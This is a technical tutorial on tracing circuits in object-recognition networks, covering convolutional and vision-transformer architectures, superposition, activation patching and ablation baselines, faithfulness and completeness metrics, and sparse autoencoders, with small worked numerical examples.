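# Tracing circuits in object-recognition networks

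## Object-recognition networks and the idea of a circuit

An object-recognition network is a neural network that takes the pixels of an image and returns a score for each category on a list, such as "zebra", "school bus" or "bee eater". Engineers choose its architecture and training procedure, but training sets the millions of numerical weights that do the recognising, and nobody writes or labels them. Circuit analysis is the attempt to work out, from those weights and the signals they produce on particular images, which parts of the network cause it to recognise a given object and how those parts pass information to one another. It is part of a wider field called mechanistic interpretability. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of that field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count work as mechanistic only if the analyst engages with the network's internals and supports causal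 claims by intervening on them.

Most circuit work on images concerns two architectures, the convolutional network and the vision transformer. They store and move information differently, so a "connection" means something different in each.

### Convolutional networks

A convolutional network represents an image as a stack of grids of numbers, called channels. A colour photograph starts as three channels (red, green and blue), and each layer turns the stack it receives into a new one. The number at each position in a channel, called an activation, measures how strongly a particular pattern is present around that position in the image. The pattern might be a curve at a certain angle or, in later layers, a wheel.

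A kernel is the small grid of weights, often 3×3 or 5×5, that links one channel to a channel in the next layer. To compute a new channel at some position, the network lays each kernel over the matching neighbourhood of its input channel, multiplies weight by activation, and adds up the results over all input channels. It then adds a constant, the bias, and replaces any negative total with zero. That last step is the ReLU ("rectified linear unit"). In symbols,

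$$a_j(p) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b_j + \sum_i \sum_u K_{ij}(u)\, x_i(p+u)\Big), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(s) = \max(0, s).$$

Here $x_i$ is channel $i$ of the earlier layer, $a_j$ is channel $j$ of the next, $K_{ij}$ is the kernel between them, $b_j$ is the bias, and $u$ runs over the positions inside the kernel. If the weight at offset $u$ is positive, activity in channel $i$ at that relative position pushes channel $j$ up, and if it is negative, the activity pushes channel $j$ down. A kernel therefore has a spatial meaning. For example, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that launched circuit analysis under that name, described a car detector whose kernels favour windows at the top of its field and wheels at the bottom.

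Without the ReLU, any number of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum of pixels. A negative bias combined with the ReLU can keep a channel's output at zero unless several kinds of evidence are present together.

Because the same kernel slides over the whole image, all the neurons in a channel compute the same function, each at a different place. Circuit researchers therefore usually count a whole channel as one neuron. Counted this way, InceptionV1, the convolutional network that Olah and colleagues studied, has about 10,000 neurons, according to Distill, the online journal that published the essay. Like most networks in this field, InceptionV1 was trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories.

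### Vision transformers

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, applied the transformer, an architecture designed for text, to images with as few changes as possible. Their vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches and processes them as a sequence, the way a text transformer processes words. An image of 224 by 224 pixels and a patch side of 16 give 196 patches, each holding 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector of fixed width, and the network adds a learned position vector because nothing else in the sequence records the patch's location. The network also puts one extra vector, the class token, in front of the patches. This token corresponds to no part of the image. It gathers information from the patches through the layers, and the network makes its prediction from the token's final state.

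The 197 vectors then pass through a series of layers. ViT-Base, the size that circuit studies tend to use, has 12 layers, a width of 768 and 12 attention heads per layer. An attention head moves information between positions. At each position it computes three short vectors (64 numbers each in ViT-Base): a query, a key and a value. The better the query at position $s$ matches the key at position $t$, the more of the value at $t$ the head copies to $s$:

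$$\mathrm{head}(x)_s = W_O \sum_t A_{st}\, W_V x_t, \qquad A_{st} = \mathrm{softmax}_t\!\left(\frac{(W_Q x_s)\cdot(W_K x_t)}{\sqrt{d}}\right).$$

The softmax turns the match scores into positive weights that sum to one, and $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out that two parts of the formula can be studied separately. The matrix $A$ determines which positions a head reads from, and the product $W_O W_V$ determines what information it moves from them.

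The MLP ("multi-layer perceptron") comes after the attention heads. It is a small two-layer network that transforms the vector at each position separately and moves no information between positions.

Neither the heads nor the MLP overwrite the vector they read. They add to it. If $z_\ell$ stands for the vectors after layer $\ell$, then

$$z'_\ell = z_{\ell-1} + \sum_h \mathrm{head}_{\ell,h}(z_{\ell-1}), \qquad z_\ell = z'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(z'_\ell),$$

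and writing this out from the first layer to the last, layer $L$, gives

$$z_L = z_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Big(\sum_h \mathrm{head}_{\ell,h}(z_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(z'_\ell)\Big).$$

The running sum is called the residual stream. In ViT-Base, its final value at any position is the starting vector plus 156 contributions, from 144 heads and 12 MLPs. Elhage and colleagues compare the stream to a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and keeps whatever one component adds until another cancels it. A head in layer 2 can therefore feed the MLP in layer 11 directly. A plain stack of convolutions has no such direct connections between distant layers.

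The formulas leave out the normalisation that the network applies to the stream before each component reads it. This amounts to rescaling the stream by a factor that depends on the image. For a single image, the factor is a known number and the accounting of contributions still works. Comparing contributions across images is less straightforward because the factor varies.

The two architectures also differ in how much of the image can influence a unit. A convolution takes input only from nearby positions in the layer below, so the region of the image that influences a unit grows layer by layer. Attention can draw on the whole image from the first layer. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads in the lowest layers attend to most of the image, while others in the same layers attend locally.

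### From activations to a class score

A network's raw score for a class is its logit. A softmax over all the logits gives probabilities, but circuit work mostly stays with the logits because they are closer to sums. In a supervised vision transformer, one trained on labelled photographs, the logit for class $c$ is a weighted sum of the class token's final, normalised vector $y$:

$$\mathrm{logit}_c = w_c \cdot y + b_c.$$

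Many convolutional networks do much the same after averaging each channel of the last layer over all positions. Because the transformer's stream is additive, $y$ is a rescaled sum of contributions, and the zebra logit splits into one term per head and per MLP. Each term covers only what that component writes directly to the class token. A head that gathers information about stripes into a patch vector, which a later head then reads, may have a direct term of zero and still be indispensable.

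CLIP arrives at a logit without a fixed list of classes. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million pictures with captions from the internet. Each training step took 32,768 pairs, and the training objective rewarded similar vectors for an image and its own caption and dissimilar vectors for every mismatched pair. To classify a photograph, a user writes one sentence per class, such as "A photo of a zebra.", and compares vectors:

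$$\mathrm{logit}_c = e^{\tau}\, \frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}\cdot\frac{t_c}{\lVert t_c\rVert},$$

where $v$ is the image vector, $t_c$ is the text vector for class $c$, and $\tau$ is a learned constant that sets the scale. The dot product of the two normalised vectors is their cosine similarity. In effect the text encoder writes the weights $w_c$ that a supervised network would have learned from labels. On ImageNet this gave 76.2% accuracy without any of the 1.28 million labelled training photographs, as good as the original ResNet-50, a standard supervised convolutional network.

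For circuit analysis, the two readouts are nearly interchangeable. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) traces circuits in a supervised ViT-Base, using the logit from the classification head, and in OpenCLIP, a CLIP-type model, using the logit from the image–text dot product. But a CLIP class is defined by its wording, which can be ambiguous. ImageNet has classes for both the construction crane and the bird, and the word "crane" alone would give both the same text vector and therefore the same logit on every image.

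### Units, features and circuits

A unit is any part of the network that an analysis treats as one piece, such as a neuron, a channel, an attention head or an entire MLP. A feature is a direction in a layer's activations that tracks some property of the image. A direction gives each neuron in the layer a weight, and the feature's strength is the weighted sum of the neurons' activations. In the simplest case, only one neuron has a nonzero weight.

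Researchers have not agreed on a firm definition of a feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) weighed three definitions. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which includes arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second counts only what people can understand, which excludes anything a network has learned that people have not discovered. They leaned towards the third, which defines a feature as a property that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, though they admitted that this was slightly circular. Barez and colleagues add the causal condition that changing a feature should change the associated behaviour.

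A neuron often does not correspond to a single feature. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues checked that it was not detecting something subtle that cats and cars share. Such neurons, called polysemantic, make connections much harder to trace, because a weight between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible relations that nobody can read off separately.

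The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. This is possible because a space of $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$. Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a small network that had to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Superposition causes interference, since an active feature also produces a faint trace of its neighbours. But rare features are seldom active together, and a ReLU can filter out the faint traces.

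The toy model cannot show whether real recognition networks are polysemantic for this reason. Barez and colleagues still call superposition a hypothesis, and they cite a study in which polysemantic neurons formed even though there were enough neurons to give every feature its own.

A circuit is a subset of a network's units and connections that is claimed to produce a specified behaviour. In a graph of the circuit, the nodes are units and the edges are the connections that carry one unit's output to another. In a convolutional network, an edge is a kernel between channels in neighbouring layers. In a transformer, an edge is the part of a later component's input that an earlier component added to the residual stream, so edges can skip any number of layers.

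Some studies report only the nodes. Żukowska and colleagues object that a list of important units shows what information a network encodes but not how it travels. For example, if two heads matter for "zebra", one may read the other's output, or each may send its own evidence to the class token. The list of nodes would be the same in both cases. Edges also help with polysemantic units, since a neuron that responds to cats and cars can belong to the cat circuit through one outgoing edge and to the car circuit through another.

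### Heat maps, probes and circuits

Long before anyone traced circuits in image classifiers, people explained these networks mostly with heat maps and probes. A toy example shows which questions those methods don't answer.

Suppose a dog detector receives input from three units in the layer below, which detect ears, snouts and fur. On a photograph of a dog, each of the three units has activation 1. The weights into the dog detector are 1.0 from ears, 1.5 from snouts and 0.1 from fur, and its bias is −1, so its output is ReLU(1.0 + 1.5 + 0.1 − 1) = 1.6.

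A heat map over the pixels marks the regions that matter for the output. *Grad-CAM* (2016), a standard method, follows the gradient of a class score back to the last convolutional layer and draws a coarse map of the important areas. Here the map would highlight the dog's head. But the head includes the ears, snout and fur, so the map doesn't show which of them the detector responded to.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a layer's activations to predict some property, such as whether the image contains fur. A probe for fur would succeed easily here because the layer has an active fur unit, but its success would not show that the network recognises dogs by their fur.

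To trace the circuit, an analyst follows the connections and then tests them by setting one unit at a time to zero. The detector's output falls from 1.6 to 1.5 without the fur unit, to 0.6 without the ear unit, and to 0.1 without the snout unit. The circuit therefore runs from ears and snout to the detector, and an analyst would probably drop the fur edge as negligible. The analyst must choose what counts as negligible and how to divide credit among the units. The three losses add up to 2.6, more than the detector's entire output, because the ear and snout inputs must exceed the threshold together, so removing either one also removes part of the other's effect.

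The problem with heat maps is just as clear in full-size networks. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, studied a bird classifier on a photograph of a northern flicker, a spotted woodpecker. The ordinary heat map highlighted the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe. Such maps nearly always highlighted the head or upper body, whatever the species. When the researchers split the relevance score by channel, the largest share went to channels for a dotted texture, which was on the bird's torso. Their method goes part of the way toward tracing a circuit, because it assigns scores to internal units and can follow them down from layer to layer. These scores are still estimates of influence, and testing them requires changing the units and observing the effect on the output.

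*Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that researchers often take a high probe score as a sign that information is readable or extractable from a layer, which seems fair. But a probe does not measure whether that information has any causal role, a limitation that *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats as well established. The clearest demonstration comes from language research. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that models encode properties incidentally, so probe accuracy is a poor guide to what a model relies on for its task. There is little reason to expect image networks to be different. For example, a layer that separates a hundred dog breeds will also carry plenty of information about grass and leashes.

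None of this makes heat maps and probes useless to a circuit analyst. They are cheap, and they suggest where to intervene.

### Three claims about networks

Looking for circuits makes sense only if networks have parts worth naming. Olah and colleagues put the assumptions on the table as three claims, which they called speculative:

- **Features.** Features are the fundamental units of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and people can study and understand them rigorously.
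- **Circuits.** Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study and understand rigorously.
- **Universality.** Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" models its list of claims on three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong. The paper argues that it is better to state a strong claim that might be wrong than a weak one that could not be.

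Researchers disagreed from the start over the claim about features. Sceptics held that image networks respond mainly to texture and local structure, and that apparent "dog neurons" were misread. The dispute is hard to settle by looking at pictures, because a detector for fur texture and a detector for dogs respond to nearly the same photographs. The claim about circuits could help settle it, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of changing its weights. Of the three claims, universality had the weakest support in 2020. Olah and colleagues called their own evidence anecdotal, and said that circuit research would survive if the claim proved false, though researchers might then have to study each new network from scratch.

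The programme began with InceptionV1 and other vision models. The 2021 framework of Elhage and colleagues extended it to language models, where researchers developed most of the later tools, including sparse autoencoders, which split a layer's activations into features, and automatic searches for edges. Researchers have since applied these tools to vision models. In *Prisma*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) blamed the slow progress in vision on a lack of shared software and released a toolkit covering more than 75 image and video transformers. In 2026, Żukowska and colleagues adapted the edge searches to vision transformers, and *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) did the same with cross-layer transcoders, a newer kind of sparse model.

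## Defining the behaviour, the images and the score

"Recognises zebras" is too vague to trace, so an analyst first has to replace it with a number the network produces, choose the photographs to measure it on, and decide what the units outside a proposed circuit should output while the circuit runs. Each choice affects which units are included in the circuit, so two analysts can find different circuits for the same class without either making a mistake.

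### What to measure

The narrowest target is the activation of one unit. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), which traces graphs of sparse features through vision transformers, uses this target to study how a network builds an intermediate feature. From a layer-3 feature for the upper half of a curve, the trace led back through line detectors to colour contrasts in layer 0.

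A class logit answers a broader question: which units, anywhere in the network, raised the score for "zebra" on this image? But logits have no natural zero. Adding 1 to all 1,000 of them leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a unit that raises every logit equally would seem to support "zebra" while having no effect on the prediction. The same paper therefore subtracts the average logit over all $K$ classes:

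$$m = \mathrm{logit}_c - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{logit}_k.$$

The logit difference between two classes, such as $\mathrm{logit}_{\text{zebra}} - \mathrm{logit}_{\text{horse}}$, is a useful score for studying why the network chose one class over the other. Units for hooves and manes raise both logits, so their effects mostly cancel, while the effect of units for stripes remains. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a guide based on language models, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) trust this measure over others when the results disagree. They also warn that it can give a false positive, because the difference rises if an intervention merely lowers the wrong class's logit, as indiscriminate damage to the network often does. Checking the two logits separately helps catch this.

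To study an error, the analyst makes the wrong class the target. If a network labels some photographs of tabby cats "Border collie", the score is the collie logit minus the tabby logit on those photographs. The resulting circuit explains the mistake and may share little with the circuit for recognising collies.

Probabilities are a poor choice for the search because the same change in logits can produce very different changes in probability. If only two classes are in contention and a unit adds 2 to the logit difference, the probability of the correct class rises from 27% to 73% when the difference was −1, but only from 99.3% to 99.9% when it was 5. Accuracy is even coarser, because it changes only when another class takes first place, but Heimersheim and Nanda consider it reasonable for confirming a finished circuit. In their work on vision transformers, Żukowska and colleagues likewise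 use a logit-based measure to decide which edges to drop and classification accuracy to evaluate the resulting circuit. Their definition of a faithful circuit requires the two measures to differ, presumably so that the search isn't evaluated on the quantity it optimised.

### How the images define the concept

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) treats circuit discovery as a function that takes a set of images (the "concept dataset") and returns a list of units or edges. Those images alone define the concept, so a circuit found on photographs of crocodiles on land may perform poorly on crocodiles in water. In the paper's example, the circuit for "African crocodile" contained a unit for teeth and also a unit for birds. Changing a few images can also change the circuit, which matters when testing whether a circuit is real.

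A unit that responds to a shared background can enter a circuit in two ways. Suppose nearly all of the zebra photographs show dry grass. Methods that rank units by their average activation on the image set will pick up a grass unit even if it has no influence on the zebra logit. Methods that rank units by their effect on the logit will also pick it up if training has given it a positive influence on "zebra", which is plausible because ImageNet objects tend to appear in characteristic surroundings. In that second case the network does use grass, but it would be a mistake to present the unit as part of how the network recognises the animal.

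Cues of this kind can also be on the object itself. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* found a graffiti feature feeding into the "freight car" feature of a vision transformer, since freight cars in ImageNet often have graffiti on them.

The choice of images also limits what a circuit can explain. Żukowska and colleagues used 128 images per class and kept only those that the network classified correctly. This is suitable for studying how recognition succeeds, but the resulting circuit leaves out what happens on images the network misclassifies. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using small, controlled variations to search for a circuit and a wide range of inputs to confirm it.

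### Ablation and activation patching

The two basic operations, ablation and activation patching, overwrite an activation partway through a run and let the rest of the network continue with the new value. Ablation uses a constant, such as zero or an average, while activation patching uses the activation's value from a run on another image.

Patching uses a pair of images. The clean image contains the evidence for the behaviour, and the corrupted image lacks it but is otherwise similar. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the standard procedure as three runs:

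1. Run the network on the clean image, store its activations and record the score $m_{\text{clean}}$.
2. Run it on the corrupted image and record $m_{\text{corr}}$.
3. Run it on the corrupted image again, but overwrite one unit with its stored clean activation. Record $m_{\text{patch}}$.

The effect of the unit is the share of the lost score that the patch restores:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{m_{\text{patch}} - m_{\text{corr}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corr}}}.$$

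*Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) still uses the same formula, for models that combine vision and language. A single patch can have a large effect. In *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, Joseph (2024) changed a vision transformer's prediction from "tabby cat" to "Border collie" by patching one attention head in layer 11 at the class token. This was a demonstration, and Joseph listed as an open problem whether the head plays the same role on other images with cats and dogs.

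An analyst can also patch in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, and the two directions often give different results. The dog detector from the previous section (weights 1.0 for ears, 1.5 for snouts and 0.1 for fur, bias −1) shows why. If the corrupted image contains no dog, all three inputs and the output are zero.

| Unit patched | Output after restoring it in the corrupted run (from 0) | Output after corrupting it in the clean run (from 1.6) |
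| --- | --- | --- |
| Ears | 0 | 0.6 |
| Snout | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Fur | 0 | 1.5 |

Restoring the ear unit has no effect, but corrupting it removes 1.0 of the 1.6. Restoring a unit ("denoising") tests whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, and corrupting it ("noising") tests whether the behaviour needs it. When the behaviour requires several kinds of evidence together, noising identifies all of them and denoising may identify none. When two units are redundant, restoring either one brings the behaviour back, and corrupting only one does no harm.

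To test a whole circuit, Żukowska and colleagues patch many connections at once. If $r_u(x)$ is what unit $u$ adds to the residual stream on the clean image and $r_u(\tilde{x})$ what it adds on the corrupted one, a later unit $v$ receives

$$\mathrm{in}_v = \sum_u \big[\, i_{uv}\, r_u(x) + (1 - i_{uv})\, r_u(\tilde{x}) \,\big],$$

where $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge from $u$ to $v$ belongs to the circuit and 0 otherwise. Their search for the circuit tries edges one by one with this same rule.

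### Choosing a replacement value

Replacing an activation can worsen a network's performance in two ways, which Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information that the later layers needed. Spoofing inserts false information, so that the later layers treat the image as a different one or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Only the drop in the score caused by deletion measures the unit's importance, but the total drop includes both effects.

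**Zero ablation** assumes that an output of zero means a feature is absent. This is sensible for a convolutional channel after its ReLU, since the channel outputs zero wherever its pattern is absent. But an attention head outputs a weighted average of value vectors, which is hardly ever zero, and training has adapted the later layers to its usual contribution. Removing even an irrelevant head can therefore disturb relevant units in later layers. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports the practical consequence in language models, where circuits had to be larger under zero ablation than under mean ablation to perform well.

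**The dataset mean** keeps the constant part of a unit's output and removes what varies between images. Using it assumes that the mean is neutral, which depends on the images averaged. The mean of a stripe unit over zebra photographs still signals stripes, so ablating the unit this way would make it look unimportant. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of language models, avoids this problem by taking the mean over corrupted inputs. The mean can also be a value that no image produces. If a unit is at 10 on 5% of images and at 0 on the rest, its mean is 0.5, and every ablated run contains a faint trace of the pattern.

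*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* uses the **dataset median**, which avoids leaving a faint trace of a sparse feature. If the feature is active on fewer than half of the images, its median is exactly zero. But the sparse autoencoders in that study keep a fixed number of features active at each patch, so setting many features to their medians at once can leave far fewer active than any photograph would.

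**The activation from a corrupted image** is at least a value that the network produced. Using it as a replacement assumes that the corrupted image lacks the evidence but otherwise matches the clean one. If the match is close, the replacement may also leak information about the clean image, as Li and Janson point out.

Patching can combine activation values that each occur naturally into a combination that doesn't. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a geometric example. Suppose that two units' activations on images of one class always lie within a circle of radius 1. One image gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the region the class produces. Grant and colleagues prove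 that enough patching of this kind produces activations outside the natural region for nearly every shape of region except a box aligned with the axes. This is harmless if the later layers ignore the difference. But it can also activate a normally dormant pathway that produces the expected output, so that the experiment appears to confirm a mechanism the network doesn't normally use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites a further result, that interaction effects in patching estimates grow with the distance between the clean and patched activations, which is a reason to keep the two images as similar as possible.

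Li and Janson measured how much the choice of replacement matters in GPT-2 small, a language model, on the task of completing a sentence with the right person's name. For each component, they searched for the constant replacement that did the least damage. For the median component, this damage was only 11% of the damage from zero ablation, 33% of that from mean ablation, and 18% of that from an activation taken from a random other input, so most of the damage from these three methods was spoofing. It was 89% of the damage from an activation taken from a carefully paired corrupted input. The ratios in image networks may be different, but the results favour paired images where good pairs exist.

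### Removing the object from a photograph

Good pairs of inputs are easy to make in text. Replacing "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum" in a prompt changes the fact but keeps the grammar the same. An image of a zebra has no single token to replace, because the zebra is spread over dozens of patches. It is also unclear what any one patch represents. Joseph gives the example of a yellow patch on a goldfinch, which might represent "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal".

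Photographs don't come in exact pairs of clean and corrupted images, but researchers can draw such pairs if the images are simple enough. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) used vision transformers that count shapes. In one pair, the clean image held a rectangle and two squares, and the network's count on the corrupted version was 1. Patching in the rectangle's vector from the clean run raised the count to 2 in two of the later layers, but never to 3.

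The early workaround was random noise, which needs no second image. Zhang and Nanda found that in language models, noise and word swaps gave different results for which attention heads were important. They also found tentative evidence that noise broke the mechanism under study, because a head that normally detects a repeated name largely stopped doing so. For models that combine vision and language, *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2024) replaces noise with existing pairs of images that differ in one property, and *V-SEAM* (2025) edits objects, attributes or relations in the image.

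Noise isn't always misleading. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) found that noise gave a weaker contrast than closely matched image pairs, but when it did change the model's verdict, the critical layer was within two layers of the one found with the pairs. *Where To Look?* (2026) compared blur with noise from a diffusion process. In most models, the correlation between a region's causal importance and its location was close to zero under both, though in one model it changed sign from one to the other.

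For object recognition, Żukowska and colleagues cut the object out and fill the hole. They took their pairs from ForAug, a method and dataset that Nauen, Moser and colleagues (2025), in *ForAug*, built for a different purpose, to train classifiers on objects pasted onto new backgrounds. A segmentation model receives the class name along with a broader category ("a sorrel, a type of horse") and proposes up to three outlines. For each outline, an inpainting model replaces the object with plausible surroundings. Six trained classifiers then help to choose the best outline:

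$$\text{score} = \log \bar{P}_{\text{object}}(c) + \log\big(1 - \bar{P}_{\text{background}}(c)\big) + \lambda \log\Big(1 - \Big|\tfrac{\text{object size}}{\text{background size}} - \varepsilon\Big|\Big).$$

$\bar{P}(c)$ is the average probability that the classifiers assign to the true class $c$, computed once for the cut-out object on grey and once for the filled background. The last term, with $\lambda = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, discourages very large outlines. The background term is the valuable one for circuit tracing because it tends to select backgrounds that contain little evidence for the class. If the classifiers still assign the filled background a 60% probability of "zebra", the term is log 0.4 ≈ −0.92, while at 5% it is −0.05. Nauen and colleagues also discard backgrounds that are at least 80% inpainted, about a tenth of the total, because they tend to look synthetic.

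The search now leaves background content out of the circuit. Suppose that unit $u$ responds only to grass. The grass is the same in both images, so $r_u(x) = r_u(\tilde{x})$, and the sum for $\mathrm{in}_v$ is the same whether $i_{uv}$ is 1 or 0. Removing the edge has no effect, so the search discards it. Some units located at background patches may still remain in the circuit, because attention can copy information about the zebra there.

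The grass can still affect the result when it drops out of the explanation, because the corrupted run supplies the grass signal along every edge outside the circuit. If the zebra logit rises only when stripes and grass are both present, the grass contributes to the test without appearing in the diagram. The circuit then explains how the network recognises a zebra given its surroundings. To test whether the network relies on those surroundings, an analyst needs a pair of images with the same zebra on two backgrounds. Inpainting also can't separate an object from cues on its surface. Removing a freight car also removes its graffiti, so a graffiti unit's activation would differ between the images and the unit could stay in the circuit.

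The object's replacement also affects which units the image pair isolates. If grass replaces the zebra, the pair isolates everything that depends on the animal, including units for legs and fur. If a horse replaces the zebra, those units are active in both images, so they largely cancel out, leaving the units that distinguish zebras from horses.

### Faithfulness, completeness and sparsity

With a score $m$ and a replacement value, the analyst can measure a circuit $C$ in a full network $G$. Faithfulness is the share of the behaviour that remains when everything outside the circuit takes its replacement value:

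$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m(\varnothing)$ is the score of the empty circuit, with every unit replaced. Suppose the full network scores 8 on a zebra photograph, the fully corrupted network scores 1, and the circuit scores 6.6. Then

$$F(C) = \frac{6.6 - 1}{8 - 1} = 0.8.$$

The circuit accounts for 80% of the gap between the two runs. That percentage depends heavily on the baseline, as a few invented alternatives show when the circuit's score stays at 6.6:

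| Baseline | $m(\varnothing)$ | Faithfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All units at zero | −2 | 0.86 |
| Object inpainted | 1 | 0.80 |
| All units at the dataset mean | 4 | 0.65 |
| Object inpainted badly, with the hind legs still visible | 6 | 0.30 |

In practice the 6.6 would change too, because the units outside the circuit would send the circuit different values. A faithfulness figure therefore means little without its replacement value, and figures from different baselines aren't comparable.

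Faithfulness can also exceed 1, because some units lower the score. A circuit that omits them may score 8.7 where the full network scores 8, giving a faithfulness of 1.1. Such a circuit fails to reproduce the network, even though its faithfulness looks excellent. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* caps these values at 1, which stops them from inflating an average but doesn't penalise the omission.

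Żukowska and colleagues avoid the baseline in the formula by reporting the circuit's classification accuracy as its faithfulness. This is easy to interpret but less demanding. Accuracy doesn't change if the zebra logit falls from 8 to 6.6 and the next-highest class scores 3. A circuit that would favour "zebra" on other images too also loses no accuracy if it is tested only on zebra photographs.

Completeness reverses the experiment. The analyst replaces the circuit, leaves the rest of the network, written $G \setminus C$, working normally, and measures the loss:

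$$\text{completeness}(C) = 1 - F(G \setminus C) = \frac{m(G) - m(G \setminus C)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

(Some papers use "completeness" for $F(G \setminus C)$ itself, so lower is better.) If the zebra network scores 4.5 without the circuit, completeness is (8 − 4.5)/(8 − 1) = 0.5. The circuit produces 80% of the behaviour by itself, but half of it remains when the circuit is removed, which suggests the network has other routes to the same answer.

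Sparsity is the share of the network's edges that the circuit leaves out:

$$\text{sparsity}(C) = 1 - \frac{|E_C|}{|E|},$$

where $|E_C|$ and $|E|$ count the edges in the circuit and in the full network. A circuit with 900 of 10,000 edges has a sparsity of 0.91. Żukowska and colleagues report the share that remains, here 9%. The figure is necessary because the entire network is a perfectly faithful and complete circuit that explains nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda would rather recover 80% of the behaviour with 1% of the components than 90% with 10%.

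Random circuits of the same size provide a reference point for these scores. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* averaged its measures over a range of circuit sizes in a supervised vision transformer. Its traced circuits reached a faithfulness of 94% and a completeness of nearly 100%, compared with 30% and 78% for randomly chosen features. Removing many arbitrary features does almost as much damage as removing the right ones, so a completeness of 78% could be mistaken for good evidence without the random baseline.

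## Choosing the units and finding out what they respond to

An analyst can compute faithfulness, completeness and sparsity for a circuit made of any kind of unit, so these scores don't determine which units to use. The choice matters because a circuit diagram explains recognition only if people can say what each node responds to.

### Neurons, channels, heads and features

The simplest unit is the neuron, or in a convolutional network the channel, because it is already part of the network and can be found without a second model. But it may be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues counted 25 relations between two neurons with five meanings each. Training may have made the weight between them positive because of only one relation, such as cat faces being evidence for cats, and the other 24 may be side effects that other neurons cancel. The weight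 alone doesn't show which relation was responsible. With a third neuron of the same kind in the path, there are 125 possible readings.

Treating a channel as one unit also hides where in the image the channel responds. A diagram in which a wheel channel feeds a car channel looks the same whether the wheel is under the car or leaning against a wall.

Using attention heads as the units gives a much smaller diagram, since ViT-Base has only 144 of them. The diagram shows how information moves between patches, but not what that information is. A head might move colour information on one image and shape information on another, and *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* notes that heads, too, are often polysemantic. A whole MLP is an even coarser unit.

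Sparse features are directions that a second model, called a sparse autoencoder, learns from a layer's activations. Researchers hope that each direction has one meaning. Anything the autoencoder fails to capture is missing from the circuit diagram, and features of the residual stream don't show which attention head or MLP computed them.

Most researchers who trace circuits have chosen either coarse components or sparse features because they considered neurons unreadable. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that this is unnecessary in language models, where circuits of plain neurons can also be small. The evidence from vision so far favours features. In a supervised ViT-Base, neuron circuits reached an average faithfulness of 61%, compared with 94% for feature circuits found by the same method. Other researchers still use neurons but split each one according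 to the inputs that activate it.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let $x$ be the activation vector at one patch, with $d$ numbers. A TopK sparse autoencoder turns it into a list $z$ of $f$ feature activations, where $f$ is usually much larger than $d$, and then rebuilds $x$ from that list:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

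The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ gives each feature a raw score, and TopK keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction, so the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is a weighted sum of $k$ directions plus a constant offset. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, used 7,680 features for layers of 768 numbers and kept 38 active at each patch.

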